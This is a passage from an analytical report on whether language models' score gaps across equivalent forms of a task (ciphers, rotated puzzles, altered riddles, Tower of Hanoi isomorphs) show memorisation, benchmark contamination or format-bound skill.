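Tahmasebi and Weber produced a clean example of such a habit by training a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to count the edges of 10-node graphs. It had 0.8 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the language models they tested. They trained it on about 1.5 million freshly generated graphs, all written in one standard way, and tested it on 2,000 other graphs.

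The model scored 100% on test graphs in the standard format and 85% on random rewritings of them. Its prediction changed across rewritings for 72% of the graphs. The 15-point gap can't come from memorised answers to the test graphs, because they were held out of training. The model had learned to count edges, but its method partly depended on how the graphs were written. Averaging its predictions over 16 rewritings of each graph raised its accuracy to 99.5%.

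When Tahmasebi and Weber rewrote every training graph in a random equivalent form, the same network gave the same prediction for every form of a graph. Rewriting only 10% of the training graphs had the same effect. A fairly small amount of variety in the training data can therefore determine whether a model scores lower on new forms.

This is one tiny network on one task, and it predicts a count without writing out any reasoning. It shows that a skill tied to one format can cause a gap in scores between forms, but not that it usually does in large models. Still, the graph-trained G1 models in *Lost in Serialization* apparently used a numbering shortcut that looks similar.

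### Common and rare versions of a task

Large language models learn from text in which some tasks appear far more often than others. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that this would make models less accurate on the rare version of a task, even when it is no harder. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pairs of tasks that differ mainly in how common they are. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

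| Common version | Accuracy | Rarer version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher that shifts letters by one | 82% | Shift of two | 2% |
| Join the first letters of several words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

The cipher task is the closest to a test of equivalent forms. McCoy and colleagues enciphered the same 100 news sentences with every shift from 1 to 25, told the model which shift they had used, and gave an example. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and below 3% on all the others. Those three shifts are the most common in C4, a large collection of web text. A shift of 3 is well known because Julius Caesar used it, and people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers.

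Memorised sentences can't explain the difference between shifts, because the sentences were the same for every shift. Difficulty doesn't explain it either, since a shift of two should be no harder than a shift of three. GPT-4 seems to have had a skill that worked on new messages, but only in familiar ciphers.

The arithmetic example is more ambiguous. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and web pages often give a temperature in both units, so GPT-4 may have learned the procedure or recalled some of the pairs.

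Sorting numbers is a useful control because ascending and descending order are about equally common in C4, whereas alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so working backwards is not difficult in itself.

How common the answer is matters as well. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

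$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{answer})\,P(\text{answer}).$$

With a known cipher, only one answer fits the input, so it shouldn't matter how probable that answer is as English text. But if the model's estimate of the fit is imprecise, several answers remain possible, and the model will tend to favour the more probable English. When each letter was shifted by 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences whose words were in an improbable order. With a shift of 12, it decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A new form can therefore lower a score just by making the right answer less probable as text.

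McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare versions of a task are harder for language models, not that models can't do them. They used simple prompts, and they acknowledge that step-by-step reasoning can raise accuracy a lot.

### The same tests on a reasoning model

A year later, the same group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that the performance gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared on the original tests but returned on harder ones. When every word in a list began with *i*, so the first letter didn't help with sorting, o1-preview was again better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

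Some differences showed up only in the amount of reasoning. o1-preview correctly formed acronyms from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. Two forms of a task can therefore have nearly the same accuracy even when one takes more reasoning, at least if the model gets almost everything right on both.

o1-preview's accuracy on ciphers also still depended on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a related problem in DeepSeek-R1, which decoded a cipher correctly but repeatedly treated the result as suspect in its reasoning because it "does not make sense in English". These models are old by now, and the size of the effects is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.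 But the results show that training a model to reason can reduce this kind of gap without removing its cause.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

The specific wrong answers a model gives can be better evidence of recall than a lower score. A model that misreads an altered puzzle could give any of many wrong answers, so if it gives the answer to the original puzzle, recall is a much more likely cause than misreading.

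*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used this idea in a test called Unpuzzles, which changes a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. In one original, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens them all, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one, and so on, until ten lockers are left open. The altered puzzle stops after the second person, so 50 are open, but a Gemini model still answered 10.

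Each of these "unpuzzles" poses a different problem from the original, usually with a different answer, so they are not equivalent forms. But they are easier than the originals and just as easy to read, so extra work is unlikely to explain a lower score. All ten models did worse on them. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, and o3, which did best on the unpuzzles, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%.

Malek and colleagues also read the solutions of eight of the models. They found assumptions or steps from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions to the unpuzzles, and 22 of those 38 repeated the old solution almost exactly and reached a wrong answer. For GPT-4o, the corresponding numbers were 76 and 31.

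Correct answers sometimes included material from the original puzzle, which a count of wrong answers alone would miss. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both take the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can ever be the same colour. The answer is no, and the standard proof uses remainders after division by three. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each can meet a yellow one and all the chameleons end up maroon. o1 correctly answered yes, but its solution used remainders and did not include this pairing.

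For 64 of the unpuzzles, Malek and colleagues made a third version that kept the same logic but changed the setting, for example by replacing chameleons with football fans. The table shows results for six of the nine models tested on all three versions.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
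| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

Every model did better when the trivial problem no longer resembled the famous one. Malek and colleagues take this as further evidence that memorised puzzles caused the errors.

The way Malek and colleagues chose the problems exaggerates this improvement. The instructions for writing an unpuzzle were to keep changing it until large models got it wrong, ideally by giving the old answer. In contrast, a version in a new setting was kept only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. The middle column therefore understates how well models do on altered puzzles in general, and the last column overstates it. For o3, the two columns differ by only about three problems out of 64.

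A different comparison in the same data avoids much of this bias. Seven of the nine models solved more of the famous puzzles than of the trivial problems in new settings, even though the selection favoured the trivial ones. For o1 the difference was 18 points. A model that worked everything out from scratch would probably not find the hard problems easier.

### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. One was a version of BRAINTEASER's cowboy riddle in which the horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, the cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Monday, so there is no puzzle to explain.

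The nine models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions, while 100 people scored 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the altered versions. About 91% of the models' errors on the altered versions came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

A lower score on altered riddles doesn't by itself show that the models recalled the originals. A question that ends "How is this possible?" usually has a trick, so the models may have learned to expect one without memorising particular riddles. To test for recall, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

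Remembering a riddle would produce this pattern if it interfered with answering a slightly different question. General difficulty with the wording would have lowered accuracy on both versions. However, the experiment tested only quick answers, since none of the models used an extended reasoning mode and the prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same kind of error on a larger set of 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. Eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones, often repeating solutions that no longer fitted.

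A model that gives the old answer to an altered task hasn't necessarily memorised it. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) examines cases where a model's answer to an altered linguistics puzzle contradicts the evidence in the puzzle. The model might have memorised the published solution, or it might have filled in a likely pattern from languages it knows well. The paper leaves the question open and suggests testing paraphrases and newly written puzzles in extinct languages.

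### Comparing published puzzles with new ones

Researchers can estimate how much of a form gap comes from recall by comparing the gap on published puzzles with the gap on new puzzles of the same kind, which cannot have been in any model's training data. Here is an example with invented scores.

| | Original form | Changed form | Form gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published puzzles | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
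| New puzzles | 62% | 58% | 4 points |

Recall can't contribute to the gap on the new puzzles, so those 4 points must come from format-bound skill, reading cost or chance. If the change of form costs the published puzzles the same 4 points, the other 16 are the estimated effect of having met them before:

$$(80-60)-(62-58)=16.$$

If recall played no part, the gap between scores on the original and new forms should be about the same for both sets. For example, a model whose skill is simply tied to the original format might score 80% on the original form and 60% on the new one in each set.

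The estimate assumes that the new puzzles are as hard as the published ones, are written in the same style, and are not old puzzles with different names. The similar scores in the changed form, 60% and 58%, are some evidence that the two sets are equally hard. The method also assumes that the model can't recall the published puzzles in their changed form. If it could, the similar scores would be misleading.

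Another assumption is that changing the form lowers the score by the same number of points on both sets. It might instead make a fixed share of the attempts that would have succeeded fail. If that share were a quarter, a score of 80% would fall to 60% and a score of 62% to 46.5%. The gaps would be 20 and 15.5 points, and the 4.5-point difference would have nothing to do with recall. In the invented results, the model lost 25% of its score on the published puzzles and about 6% on the new ones, so recall remains the better explanation under either assumption.

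The comparison also needs many puzzles, because it combines the errors of four scores. Suppose each set has 100 puzzles, with one attempt at each form. When the form changes, the model fails 26 published puzzles it had solved and solves 6 it had failed. On the new set, those counts are 12 and 8. The score therefore drops 20 points on the published set and 4 on the new set. The difference of 16 points has a standard error of about 7 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 30. With 400 puzzles in each set and the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 9 and 23.

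The remaining 4 points could still reflect skill that only works in the original form, or difficulty reading the new one. Asking the model to write the changed puzzle back in its original form would show how often it misreads the puzzle. Another possible test is to train the model on fresh examples in the new form, though this could improve its reading as well as its skill.

Khouja and colleagues made a comparison of this kind using five unpublished linguistics problems, too few to rule out a moderate contribution from memorised answers.

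### Why equal scores don't rule out contamination

A model that does equally well on every form of a task may still have memorised it, because its training data may have contained the other forms too. This would be a kind of contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in the training data. Developers of ARC solvers rotate and recolour their training puzzles. If someone did the same with test puzzles and their answers, a model trained on the results could recall the answer in every orientation.

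In the invented example, such a model might score 80% on both forms of the published puzzles but 62% and 58% on the two forms of the new ones. Its form gap on the published puzzles would be zero, so only the drop of about 20 points from published to new puzzles would reveal the contamination.

Training a model on paraphrased test questions can also contaminate the test. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) trained vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on reworded test questions chosen to share as few phrases as possible with the originals. The models' scores on the original questions went up.

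Filters that look for matching text are bad at catching training examples that pose essentially the same problem as a test question in other words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for these "semantic duplicates". It found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

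Their definition covers equivalent forms and also more general problems whose solutions solve the test problem. Some of the overlap is also unavoidable. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which programmers do so often that any large collection of code will contain solutions to it.

Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half of MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning problems, and tested it on both halves. The copies came with worked solutions from a stronger model.

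| Benchmark and training | Half used in training | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR, before training | – | 66.0% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR, reworded copies | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP, before training | – | 46.4% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP, reworded copies | 55.1% | 53.6% |

When the model trained on exact copies of MBPP exercises, most of its gain was on those exercises, so comparing its scores on them with its scores on new exercises would have revealed the contamination. On MuSR, the model improved just as much on the half of the problems it had not trained on, so comparing scores on published and new problems would not have revealed the contamination.

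The MuSR gain evidently came from the model getting better at MuSR problems in general, perhaps partly by imitating the worked solutions, and not from recalling particular answers. Whether that makes the score misleading depends on how far the skill extends. Accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%, which Spiesberger and colleagues take as a sign that the skill was narrow. But that is close to what random guessing would score, so those puzzles may have been too hard to show any improvement. After training on reworded MBPP exercises, the model also improved on another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

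Much smaller amounts of contamination also had an effect. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate a given MBPP problem. They trained three models on data containing reworded MuSR problems at that rate. On the MuSR problems they had not trained on, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean version got worse during training.

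Searching the training data is more direct than inferring contamination from scores, but it is possible only when the developer publishes the data. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's training data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark Olmo 3's developers had used to report the model's performance. The developers have since corrected the error.

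## Whether reasoning about structure requires equal scores

The argument that a gap in scores between equivalent forms reveals memorisation relies on the more general claim that a solver reasons about a problem's structure only if it does equally well on every form. The structure is what all the forms have in common, such as which cells touch or which moves are legal.

As stated, the claim is that a model must score equally on equivalent forms if it reasons about structure. This is false if a solver can reason from structure and still score unequally. People often also assume the converse, that a model with no form gap must understand the problem. A solver that scores equally without reasoning from structure would be a counterexample.

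### The same puzzle with disks and with monsters

The Tower of Hanoi has three disks of different sizes on three pegs. The solver must reach a target arrangement by moving one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the 1970s, the psychologists John Hayes and Herbert Simon rewrote the puzzle as stories about three monsters of different sizes holding globes.

In the Monster Move version, the monsters pass globes to each other. A monster with two globes may pass on only the larger, and a monster may not receive a globe if it already holds a larger one. In the Monster Change version, each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size. If two monsters hold globes of the same size, only the larger monster may change its globe, and no monster may change its globe to the same size as a larger monster's globe.

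| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| disk | globe | monster |
| peg | monster | globe size |
| smallest disk | largest globe | largest monster |
| move a disk to another peg | pass a globe to another monster | change the size of a monster's globe |

Each version has the same 27 arrangements (three things, each in any of three places) and the same legal moves between them. Yet people took about twice as long on average to solve Change problems as Move problems (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991, *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*). Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) tested a wider range of versions and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original puzzle with disks and pegs.

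The versions differ in how much a person has to keep in mind to check whether a move is legal. In one experiment, people saw single moves very briefly and judged whether each was legal. They were faster when they had to compare two globes held by the same monster than when different monsters held them. The Change problem is harder still because the solver has to imagine a globe at its new size before comparing it with another.

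These delays are too short to explain the whole difference in solution time. Kotovsky and colleagues explained the rest by looking at the order of people's moves. At first, people moved slowly and made no net progress, and this phase lasted longer in the harder versions. In the last minute or so, they solved the puzzle quickly, at about the same speed in every version. The timing of these final moves suggests that people were planning two moves at a time, which they had not managed before. By then they had practised the rules enough to free some memory for planning.

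Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer model of this process. Its working memory holds about five items, including the rules, the current subgoals and whatever the simulated solver has to imagine. When it holds five items, each has a 50% chance of being lost. One of the Change problem's rules takes up five places at first, compared with at most four for a rule of the Move problem. Each time the simulated solver breaks a rule, it may learn to store that rule as a single item.

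This program is a counterexample to the claim that structural reasoning requires equal performance on equivalent versions of a problem. It works from the rules and sets subgoals in both versions, so we know it reasons from structure. It still has more trouble with the Change problem because that version puts a greater load on its memory.

### The reply that people get there in the end

A defender of the claim can reply that people were slower on the hard versions but still solved them. If structural reasoning requires only equal accuracy, not equal speed, the monster problems are no longer a counterexample.

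The classic experiment on mental rotation fits this reply. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971), Shepard and Metzler showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes. Half the pairs showed the same object at two angles, and the other half showed an object and a mirror image that no rotation could make match. For matching pairs, response time rose linearly with the angle between the objects, from about one second at 0 degrees to more than four seconds at 180 degrees. Only about 3% of all answers were wrong.

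The final phase of the Tower of Hanoi experiments fits too. Once people had learned the rules well enough to plan, they solved every version at about the same speed. Someone who plans easily with disks and gets stuck with monsters still has the ability to plan, but a heavier memory load temporarily prevents them from using it. So the equal speeds don't show that people began to reason from structure only at that point, as a defender of the equal-score requirement could argue.

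The reply also makes the claim depend on the test conditions. With a limit of two seconds per pair, Shepard and Metzler's volunteers would have failed many of the pairs with large angles, so their accuracy would have differed by orientation. Similarly, someone who needs two minutes to solve one version of a puzzle and 32 minutes to solve another would solve only the first within a half-hour limit.

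*Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people solved a Monster Change problem in half the time when they could manipulate the pieces directly instead of using pencil and paper. The rules and the people's reasoning ability were presumably the same in both groups, so a gap between forms depends partly on the tools available, as well as the time.

Extra time may not remove every difference in accuracy. In the linguistics experiment by Khouja and colleagues, people scored 5.7% lower on respelled puzzles. Someone who misreads a symbol without noticing will get the wrong answer however long they spend on the rest of the problem.

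A solver that reasons from structure should still reach about the same accuracy on every form of a task if it can take as long as it needs, keep notes and check what it has read. A language model therefore needs to be allowed enough written reasoning for its accuracy to stop rising on both forms. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, formed acronyms from second letters almost as accurately as from first letters, but used many more tokens. The chess test by Hu and colleagues doesn't meet these conditions because it allowed no written reasoning.

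### Two programs that never solve anything

Equal scores are also possible without any reasoning about structure. For a set of 100 grid puzzles, a program could store a table of all 800 boards, one for each orientation of each puzzle, with their correct answers. By looking up each board, it would score 100% in every orientation, so its form gap and flip rate would both be zero.

The table contains no method for working out an answer. It also contains nothing about rotation, because the eight entries for a puzzle are as unrelated to each other as entries for different puzzles. The program will therefore fail on a new puzzle, and on a stored puzzle with the colours swapped unless someone has stored that version as well.

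A second program needs only 100 entries. It writes out all eight orientations of the board it receives, picks the one that comes first alphabetically, looks up the answer for that orientation and converts the answer back to the orientation it received. For the puzzle at the start of this report, with one lone cell and two that touch, the first string alphabetically is 001 000 110, which is the board after a quarter turn clockwise. The stored answer is "top right". If the program receives the puzzle in its original orientation, it rotates this answer a quarter turn anticlockwise and prints "top left".

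This program does use one fact about the problem's structure, that orientation doesn't matter, and it can apply that fact to new boards. Given two new boards, it can determine whether one is a rotation or reflection of the other, which the table of 800 can't do. But it has no information about which cells touch, so it can't solve either board. It scores zero on new puzzles in every orientation, so it still has no form gap.

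The next table compares both programs with the previous section's solver, which reasons perfectly but misreads more symbols in an unfamiliar form. The programs are assumed to leave unknown boards blank.

| Solver | Stored puzzles, usual form | Stored puzzles, turned | New puzzles, usual form | New puzzles, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all eight orientations | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard orientation, then lookup | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
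| Perfect reasoning, some misreading | 95% | 61% | 95% | 61% |

Only the last solver reasons about the puzzles, and it is also the only one with a form gap. Testing on new puzzles immediately identifies it as the one that reasons, but comparing orientations on the stored puzzles ranks it below the solvers that don't.

New puzzles don't work as a test when there are few enough possible boards to store an answer for each. A three-by-three grid can be filled with zeros and ones in only 512 ways, or 102 if rotations and reflections count as the same board, so a program with 102 stored answers would never fail. The test therefore needs larger grids. A 30-by-30 grid with ten colours can be filled in 10⁹⁰⁰ ways, too many for any table to store. A solver that checks which cells touch could use the same method on a larger grid, though it would have more chances to make a mistake.

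### When several answers are right

So far, each task has had one right answer, which moves with the board. When a task has several right answers, a solver can choose different ones in different orientations and always be correct.

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, compared how people and language models choose among correct answers. They made 270 puzzles of five kinds, each with three to eight correct answers. In the Sudoku puzzles, for example, the solver had to find any cell where a given digit could go without repeating in its row, column or box. In the Minesweeper puzzles, the solver had to find any hidden cell that the clues proved safe, or any they proved to be a mine.

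The study used answers from 521 American adults, of whom 104 solved a main set of 100 puzzles and 417 solved puzzles whose presentation varied. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash received the same puzzles as images and answered each one 100 times in every condition. Wang and colleagues analysed only the correct answers.

On the main set, people varied their answers much more than the models did. Wang and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy, which is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if all the correct answers are equally common. On Sudoku, it was 0.91 for people, 0.42 for Claude, 0.39 for Gemini and 0.02 for GPT, which gave practically the same answer to each puzzle every time.

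To test orientation, Wang and colleagues showed people five Sudoku and five Minesweeper boards in four ways: as drawn, mirrored left to right, mirrored top to bottom, and mirrored both ways, which is equivalent to a half turn. The digits stayed upright. Each person saw each board in only one orientation. The researchers then aligned the answers and compared how often people chose each correct cell in the original and reflected versions.

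They measured the difference by total variation distance. If *p*(*j*) and *q*(*j*) are the shares of correct answers that went to cell *j* in the two versions, then

$$d(p,q)=\frac12\sum_j |p(j)-q(j)|.$$

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two versions have no chosen cell in common. Suppose a model chooses cell A 90% of the time and cell B 10% of the time on the original board, but A 20% and B 80% on the mirrored one. The distance is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7, so 70% of the answers on one board would have to change for the shares to match. The averages from the experiment follow.

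| Board and change | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper, left to right | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Minesweeper, top to bottom | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Minesweeper, both | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Sudoku, left to right | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Sudoku, top to bottom | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Sudoku, both | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
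| Mean | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Much of the distance for people is probably due to chance. Only about 96 people gave a correct answer to each version of a board. If six cells were equally popular in both versions, two groups of that size would still differ by about 0.13 on average. After correcting for the number of tests, Wang and colleagues found a significant change in six of 30 comparisons for people and in 28 of 30 for each model.

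### Taking the first valid cell

These changes barely reduced the models' accuracy. In the experiments that varied the presentation, at least 99.3% of each model's answers were valid. A simple habit could produce both the stable accuracy and the unstable choices.

Suppose a solver checks the cells row by row from the top, left to right, and stops at the first valid one. The next table tracks three valid cells on a six-by-six board, each written as row, then column.

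| Version | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | First valid cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 5 | 3, 2 | 6, 4 | A |
| Mirrored left to right | 1, 2 | 3, 5 | 6, 3 | A |
| Mirrored top to bottom | 6, 5 | 4, 2 | 1, 4 | C |
| Both | 6, 2 | 4, 5 | 1, 3 | C |

The solver applies the rules correctly and is always right, but its total variation distance from the original is 1 in the last two rows. Mirroring left to right makes no difference on this board because the top row has only one valid cell. If it had two, mirroring would change the choice as well.

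GPT's Minesweeper results fit this habit well, with distances of about 1 for the two changes that turn the board upside down and about half that for left-to-right mirroring. Its Sudoku results fit only if the first row with a valid cell always had at least two of them, which is possible because a digit can often go in several cells of a row. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and other habits, such as starting from a corner, could give similar results.

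The instructions may have encouraged such habits. For these results, the models used a low reasoning setting and were told to give the first correct answer that "comes to mind". On the main puzzles, a higher setting didn't consistently bring the models' choices closer to people's.

A solver that picks at random from the valid cells would have a distance near 0, though it reasons no better than the one that takes the first valid cell. People's low distances are therefore not evidence that they understand the boards better. People also had up to four tries at each puzzle. Depending on the experiment, 11% to 24% of the analyzed answers came after at least one rejected attempt, which may have spread their choices further.

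The distances for people describe a group, and individuals may be less consistent. If half the people always took the first valid cell in reading order and the other half always took the last, turning the board upside down would make everyone switch cells. But the two halves would exchange answers, so the group's distance would be zero. Since each person saw a board in only one orientation, the experiment can't rule out something like this.

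Another part of the study suggests that individuals have habits of this kind. When people solved two unrelated puzzles in a row, their choice on the first helped predict their choice on the second for all ten pairs tested. The same was true for two pairs with GPT, two with Claude, and five with Gemini. People may have tended to look in the same part of the board both times, or the first puzzle may have temporarily affected their choice on the second.

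Wang and colleagues also put gold outlines around half of the valid cells and an equal number of invalid ones. The models chose outlined valid cells almost every time. People's choices also shifted toward these cells, but by less than half of the maximum possible. The models' answers were again nearly all valid, so the outlines affected their attention, or their preference among valid cells, much more than their ability to apply the rules.

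Wang and colleagues conclude that people and models probably use different strategies, which seems right. But on puzzles with several correct cells, a flip rate or total variation distance counts harmless choices among those cells as inconsistencies. The set of correct cells has to move with the board, though a solver may pick any of them. To test reasoning, a researcher should check whether each answer is in the correct set, or use puzzles with a single correct answer.

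### Rotated tic-tac-toe

A model can also say that two forms are equivalent and then fail to act on it. A well-known example is ChatGPT's discussion of "rotated tic-tac-toe". It first appeared in August 2025 in *ChatGPT-5 Tries Out “Rotated” Tic-Tac-Toe. You Be the Judge…*, a Mind Matters article by the economist Gary Smith, who lightly edited the model's replies. Futurism later retold it and credited Smith.

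Smith told GPT-5 that the board is turned 90 degrees to the right before the game starts. GPT-5 correctly answered that this is still the same game, since every winning line becomes another winning line. But when Smith asked whether the rotation makes the game harder for people, GPT-5 answered that it does, because people are used to the "upright" board. When asked to rank three rotations, it ranked 90 degrees to the right as the most confusing, followed by 90 degrees to the left and then 180 degrees.

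An empty tic-tac-toe board looks the same after any of these rotations, so a player has nothing to get used to. GPT-5 stated the fact that settles the question, then answered as if it were false. Its reasons would make some sense for a board with marks already on it, where a quarter turn changes rows into columns.

Smith had asked other models almost the same question in January 2025. In Mind Matters' *AGI Is Not Already Here. LLMs Are Still Not Even Intelligent* (2025), o1 wrote that the gameplay "might remain the same" but recommended a left rotation as a challenge for experts. In Mind Matters' *Some Lessons From DeepSeek, Compared With Other Chatbots* (2025), DeepSeek and Copilot also chose left as harder for experts, while Gemini wrote that the rotation would significantly alter the strategy. GPT-5 later chose right as the more confusing direction, which roughly contradicts the others,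 as you would expect if all of them were making up a difference.

The January article about o1 includes a better disguised example by Abhijit Mahabal, a computer scientist. In Mahabal's version of chess, knights and bishops swap both starting squares and moves. This is ordinary chess with two piece shapes exchanged, but o1's output mentioned new pitfalls and opportunities. Mahabal then exchanged the shapes as well, which restores ordinary chess, and o1 produced 1,406 words of strategy advice as if the game were new.

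These conversations are too little evidence for Smith's conclusion that language models are not intelligent in any meaningful sense. They are single exchanges with models that newer ones have long since replaced, and asking which rotation is most confusing invites the model to assume that one is more confusing than the others. The conversations do show that the models readily accepted a false assumption, even when they had just said something that contradicted it.

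The conversations don't show how well the models would play on a rotated board, because they included no moves. A researcher could test this with a position that has exactly one winning move. For example, if X holds the top-left and top-middle squares and the top-right square is empty, X wins by playing top right. After a quarter turn clockwise, the winning move is bottom right. A model that finds the winning move in all eight orientations is treating them as equivalent when it plays, regardless of what it says about rotation.

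The reverse is also possible. The small edge-counting network that Tahmasebi and Weber trained on random rewritings gave the same count for every form of a graph, but it couldn't state anything. The experiments with renumbered graphs showed that recognising a match is separate from both abilities.

People's statements can differ from their performance too. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people solved a Move problem and then a Change problem. Solving the Move problem did not help them on their first attempt at the Change problem, and a benefit appeared only by the third attempt. Their later comments about the problems had no simple relation to how well they had done.

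### What a form gap can still support

Equal or unequal scores across equivalent forms of a task can be evidence about whether a model reasons about structure, but neither is proof. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a model that reasons about structure is to produce those scores, compared with a model that doesn't.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model is equally likely to reason from structure or to use a shortcut tied to the usual orientation. A model that reasons from structure has a small gap between its scores on the usual and new forms in only 60% of tests, because it sometimes misreads the new form. A model that uses the shortcut has a small gap in 20% of tests. A small gap then raises the probability of structural reasoning from 50% to 75%, and a large gap lowers it to 33%.

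Now suppose the new form is as easy to read as the old one, so that a model that reasons about structure has a small gap in 95% of tests. A large gap then lowers the probability of structural reasoning to about 6%, which is why GPT-4o's failure on the altered Einstein puzzle is much more informative than a failure on scrambled text. A small gap raises the probability only to 83%. This figure does not account for shortcuts that work in every orientation, such as the two lookup programs, and ruling those out requires testing the model on new puzzles.

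A form gap larger than chance also supports some claims, however the model reasons. Under the conditions of the test, the score on one form is a poor estimate of the score on another. If the model reliably solves new puzzles in its better form, its failures in the other form don't show that the underlying problem is too hard for it. If the gap closes when the model has more time, a place to keep notes or a tool that reads the board, the extra work of handling the form probably caused much of the gap.
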